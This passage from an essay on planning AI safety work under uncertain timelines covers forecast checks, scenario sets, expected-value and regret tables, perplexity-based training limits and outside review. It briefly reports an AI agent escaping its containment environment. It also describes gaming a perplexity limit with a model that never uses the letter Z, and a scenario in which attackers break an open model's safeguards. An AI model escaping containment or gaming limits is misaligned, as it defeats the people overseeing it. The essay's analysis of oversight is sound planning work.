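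| Independent review | Authors overlook their own errors | Outside critics found faults that helped move the *AI 2027* timelines model by 27 months | Access to the workings, and influence over the authors | Access is growing, but influence is limited |
| Scheduled revision | Old estimates stay in use | OFHEO never updated its default weights, and doing so would have brought its warning forward by nine months | A fixed date, and time set aside | Some forecasts have it, but most plans don't |
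| Different underlying models | Agreement hides a shared error | All seven NGFS scenarios relied on one faulty damage function | Models with separate data and methods | Rarely, because many plans draw on the same few forecasts |

### Predictions that come due early

Nobody can check a plan's predictions about the arrival of powerful AI until it is too late to revise the plan. But a plan also rests on smaller claims that can be checked sooner, such as that models' written reasoning will still be readable in a year. Suppose a plan lists twelve such claims and gives each a 70% chance. If those odds are right and the claims are independent, about eight should come true, and there is only about a 4% chance that five or fewer will. If only five came true, that would be a good reason to reconsider the plan. It would be a much weaker reason if all twelve claims depended on one trend, because a single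 surprise could then make most of them false.

The authors should also commit to a scoring rule when they publish, which takes almost no effort. The choice of rule alone could move *AI 2027*'s first-year score between 58% and 84%.

Another difficulty is that published scenarios can change what people do. A company that reads about a rival automating research in 2027 may hurry to do so first. A government that reads the same scenario may slow development, which would make an accurate warning look like a bad forecast. The Bank of England has this problem too, because it changes interest rates in response to its own forecasts, so it states which rates it assumed. In November, Lifland and colleagues similarly made their 2027 forecast conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development. If somebody does slow it, graders will have to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the obvious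 tool for that is the forecasting model they are grading.

### Scenario sets that already exist

Planners who want alternative scenarios can use existing ones. *The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, offers five. They differ in whether AI-automated research leads to fast or gradual progress, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each scenario has two endings and a list of assumptions.

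To build them, CFG listed 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent, such as whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research and whether a large group of countries signs a binding safety agreement. Treating each factor as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest by similarity, and asked outside experts to challenge the result.

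This method makes omissions easier to see than they were in the Bank of England's April report. For example, CFG left out futures with powerful downloadable models and no large-scale misuse because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers, though it didn't think those futures were unlikely. That is reasonable for finding a policy's weak points, but it means the share of scenarios that contain misuse doesn't show how likely misuse is.

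A set of scenarios is useful only if someone tests a plan against it. In one ending of CFG's Plateau scenario, a group breaks the safeguards of a freely downloadable AI agent in December 2027, and hackers use it against small companies and local governments. The main defence in Hobbhahn's plan, which is for leading companies to monitor their models' reasoning, would not help against this attack because the attackers run the model themselves. The check takes an afternoon at most and shows a funder which risks need a different project.

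The set is also becoming outdated, because CFG stopped adding new developments in April 2025. In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data and progress has slowed further by late 2026. But Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's main measure of pretraining has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. AI progress could still plateau later, but a planner who wants to test that possibility would have to rewrite the scenario's first two years.

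Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths to transformative AI and gives advice for each. In the first, AI changes little until a breakthrough sets off very rapid self-improvement, so planners should prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown. In the second, AI transforms the economy first, and different people may hold power by the time AI becomes much more capable. In that case, planners should work on legal rules for AI agents and on keeping power spread out. In the third, AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, so planners should guard against manipulation and prepare for more ambitious cooperation than is possible today.

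Karnofsky's and Hobbhahn's plans both mainly concern the path of sudden self-improvement. Forethought suspects that this path gets too much attention because it is the easiest to picture, since the world at the critical moment still looks like ours. Nearcasting is practical for the same reason, so its convenience is a poor guide to how much of the field should use it. Forethought argues against expecting such a sudden change, partly because technology rarely progresses in large jumps. The acceleration of 2026 weakens that argument somewhat, though faster pretraining is still far from an AI that transforms everything at once.

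People who disagree about the future can also look for advice they all accept. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan and Kapoor had written "AI as Normal Technology", which argues that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. The two sides agreed, among other things, that alignment is unsolved, that audits and greater openness from companies would help, and that governments need to get better at tracking AI.

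Their agreement is good evidence that these measures don't depend on an early date, because the two sides would otherwise have had strong reason to disagree. But a funder can't use it to decide how to divide a budget, since people who support the same audits can still disagree completely about whether to pay for a six-year training programme.

### Choosing among three plans

Dividing the budget requires estimating what each plan would achieve at each date. In the table, early means before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, middle means the next term, and late means any time after that. The probabilities (28%, 35% and 37%) are Kokotajlo's from the spring, and the payoffs are invented.

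| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-only | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4.94 | 7 |
| Late-only | 1 | 5 | 9 | 5.36 | 9 |
| Mixed | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 4 |

The expected value of the early-only plan is 0.28 × 10 + 0.35 × 4 + 0.37 × 2 = 4.94. A plan's regret in a given scenario is the difference between its score and that of the best available plan. If AI arrives late, the early-only plan scores 2 and the late-only plan scores 9, so the early-only plan has a regret of 7.

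The mixed plan does better on both measures. The early-only plan has the higher expected value only if the chance of early arrival exceeds about 43%, assuming the other two probabilities keep their ratio. The 35–65% range that Lifland and colleagues gave in November for arrival before 2028 includes that threshold. With these payoffs, a planner whose estimate is at the bottom of the range should choose the mixed plan, and one whose estimate is at the top should choose the early-only plan.

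Regret doesn't use probabilities, which helps when planners can't agree on a forecast. But it gives a scenario with a 1% chance as much influence as one with a 60% chance. It also depends on which plans are being compared. If the planner removes the late-only plan, the largest regret of the early-only plan falls from 7 to 4, the same as the mixed plan's, even though neither plan has changed.

Changing one payoff can reverse the advice. Suppose the tools from the early-only plan also work on much later models, so that the plan scores 5 instead of 2 when AI arrives late. Its expected value rises to 6.05, slightly above the mixed plan's, and its largest regret falls to 4. The early-only plan has the higher expected value once its late-arrival score passes about 4.9, and nobody can estimate a payoff that precisely. A planner in this position would learn more from testing old tools on new models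 than from spending another month estimating the arrival date.

The mixed plan's scores are also generous. If every hour of work achieved as much as the one before, a plan that split its effort equally between the other two plans would score 5.5, 4.5 and 5.5. Its expected value would be 5.15, below that of the late-only plan. The three sixes are therefore justified only if the first half of the effort on a project achieves more than the second. This is plausible for a foundation that funds forty teams, but a team of four that splits its work may finish neither half.

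### Triggers in place of dates

Planners can make some decisions depend on a measurement, so that they don't have to bet on a date. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a rule on 22 November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the rule uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model predicts one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for a text of *N* tokens

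log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower is better. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.69 means that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects models to gain further transformative abilities as they reach about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until they can monitor AI well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

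OpenAI's scores show the advantage of such a rule. Cotra and colleagues calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then. At the old rate, models would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window, and at the new rate about seven weeks. A date set from the old trend would now be far too late, while a limit at 0.70 would apply whenever a model reached it.

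But a trigger can't start slow work in time. If a safety method takes three years to develop, then at the new rate the signal to begin would have to come 0.47 above the dangerous level. OpenAI's scores have improved by only about 0.2 since GPT-3.5 in 2022, so the signal would have come before ChatGPT existed. Projects that take years have to begin on judgement, before any measurement shows they are needed.

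The measurements are uncertain because OpenAI tested 13 models on a small sample of its own code. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. The post calls this doubtful but possible.

A larger problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss (another name for log-perplexity) but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage when a model learns by trial and error. A limit on perplexity alone would have treated the two models as roughly equal.

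Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. This worry is credible, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac managed their businesses to meet OFHEO's test.

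Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the logarithms add up to −140 for both. A model that splits the passage into 200 tokens scores 0.70, and one that splits it into 250 scores 0.56. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, but the companies would still need a common test that none of them had trained on.

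Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that companies could game the limit. They suggest that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear to respect the limit. They still think a perplexity limit would do some good as part of a larger set of rules.

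Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research than block models that reach a capability threshold without better safety. He argues that the science of risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputes over whether a model is safe enough. A cap avoids some of those disputes because an inspector can count chips without judging whether a safety method works, but it slows harmless research as well as dangerous research.

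Somebody also has to enforce the trigger. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman support limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they don't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The Bank of England's stated responses were believable because the people who announced them also set the interest rate, but no one has comparable control over all the AI companies.

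Individual companies have acted on triggers anyway. OpenAI said in the same post that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from the environment meant to contain it. Anthropic's recent training delay mixes a condition with a date. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei explains that the company moved the start from November to January because it wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. If the standard is what matters, January should be the earliest possible start, and Anthropic should be ready to announce another delay.

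A trigger based on several indicators would be harder to evade. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three: the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If a company moved its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its models' perplexity might stay steady, but the change should show up in how it divides its computing power.

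### What reviewers can see and say

The reliability of indicators from inside a company depends on the outsider who checks them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require companies to admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun working with some and plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations.

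METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of outside review. METR saw internal evidence that outsiders would not normally see, and it could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still tell readers that evidence had been removed and which important conclusions depended on it.

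Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster, which is a serious concern for anyone who wants AI to slow down. Even so, the AI Futures Project relied on METR's estimate in November when it moved its dates to 2027. Planners who adopt those dates therefore rely partly on evidence that they can't examine and that METR itself found open to more than one interpretation. A second organisation with the same access could check METR's reading without revealing anything to competitors. By contrast, when OpenAI published its perplexity scores, METR published an analysis within two days.

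A second reviewer adds little if both use the same data and methods. The same is true of forecasts. If *n* forecasts are equally good and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, together they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Twelve forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.2, and twelve with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 3.8. (Both correlations are invented. For the Bank of England and outside forecasters during the inflation surge, the figure was 0.97.) A planner who already has a date based on METR's measurements of coding would gain more from one estimate based on, for example, how quickly businesses adopt AI than from ten further readings of METR's data.

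### Whether there is time for any of this

Someone who expects powerful AI in 2027 can object that all these checks take time away from alignment work, and they would be right about some of them. CFG's scenarios took from August 2024 to April 2025, and a team with a year left can't spend eight months on alternative scenarios.

For smaller checks, the answer depends on the numbers. A check is worth doing, roughly, when

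c / T < q × g

where *c* is the time it takes, *T* the time left, *q* the chance that it leads to a better plan, and *g* how much better that plan would be. Take a two-week review with a 10% chance of raising the value of the remaining work by 30%, both invented figures. The right-hand side is 3%. With two years left, the review costs 1.9% of the time and is worth doing. With the 56 weeks that remain until the end of 2027, it costs 3.6% and isn't. A two-day version costs 0.7%, so it would still be worthwhile even if it were only a quarter as likely to find the problem.

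Planners with a short timeline have good reason to choose their checks carefully, but small checks are still better than none. Bearpark and colleagues exposed the Uzbek error by rerunning the analysis with one country left out at a time, which takes little work once the data and code are ready. Outsiders can also do much of the reviewing while the team carries on. Planners who postpone every check until they have more time will probably never do any. The Bank of England's staff had no short timeline to meet, and they were still too busy with the current forecast to repair their tools.

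### A one-page template

A planner can put the most useful checks on one page. The example is for an imaginary team that builds monitors for models' written reasoning, and all its figures are invented. The team reviews its plan every quarter. At the 2026 rate, log-perplexity falls by about 0.04 in that time, twice the width of Pachocki's window, so the indicators must be able to trigger an early review.

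| Entry | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Every claim the plan needs, with a date and a probability | Powerful AI arrives before 2029 (45%). At the end of 2027, written reasoning still reveals most sabotage in tests (60%). |
| Alternatives | What the team will do if each assumption fails, and if they fail together | Late arrival: keep the tools and start training two new researchers a year. Unreadable reasoning: move half the team to methods that look inside the model. Both: move the whole team to those methods and train researchers in them. |
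| Indicators | A measurement for each assumption, the level that triggers a response, and who supplies the figure | An outside tester plants 100 acts of sabotage a month. If the monitor misses more than 30 in two months running, the team reviews the plan within a week. For arrival, the team uses two forecasts built on different data, and reviews the plan if either moves by more than a year. |
| Revision date | A fixed date, even if nothing seems to have changed, and the scoring rule for claims due by then | 1 April 2027, then every quarter. One point for each claim that came true, compared with the number the team's probabilities implied. |
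| Reviewer | A named outsider who didn't supply the forecasts, with access to the workings and the right to publish | A researcher from another organisation, for two days a quarter. The funder releases the next payment only after the team has answered the objections in writing. |
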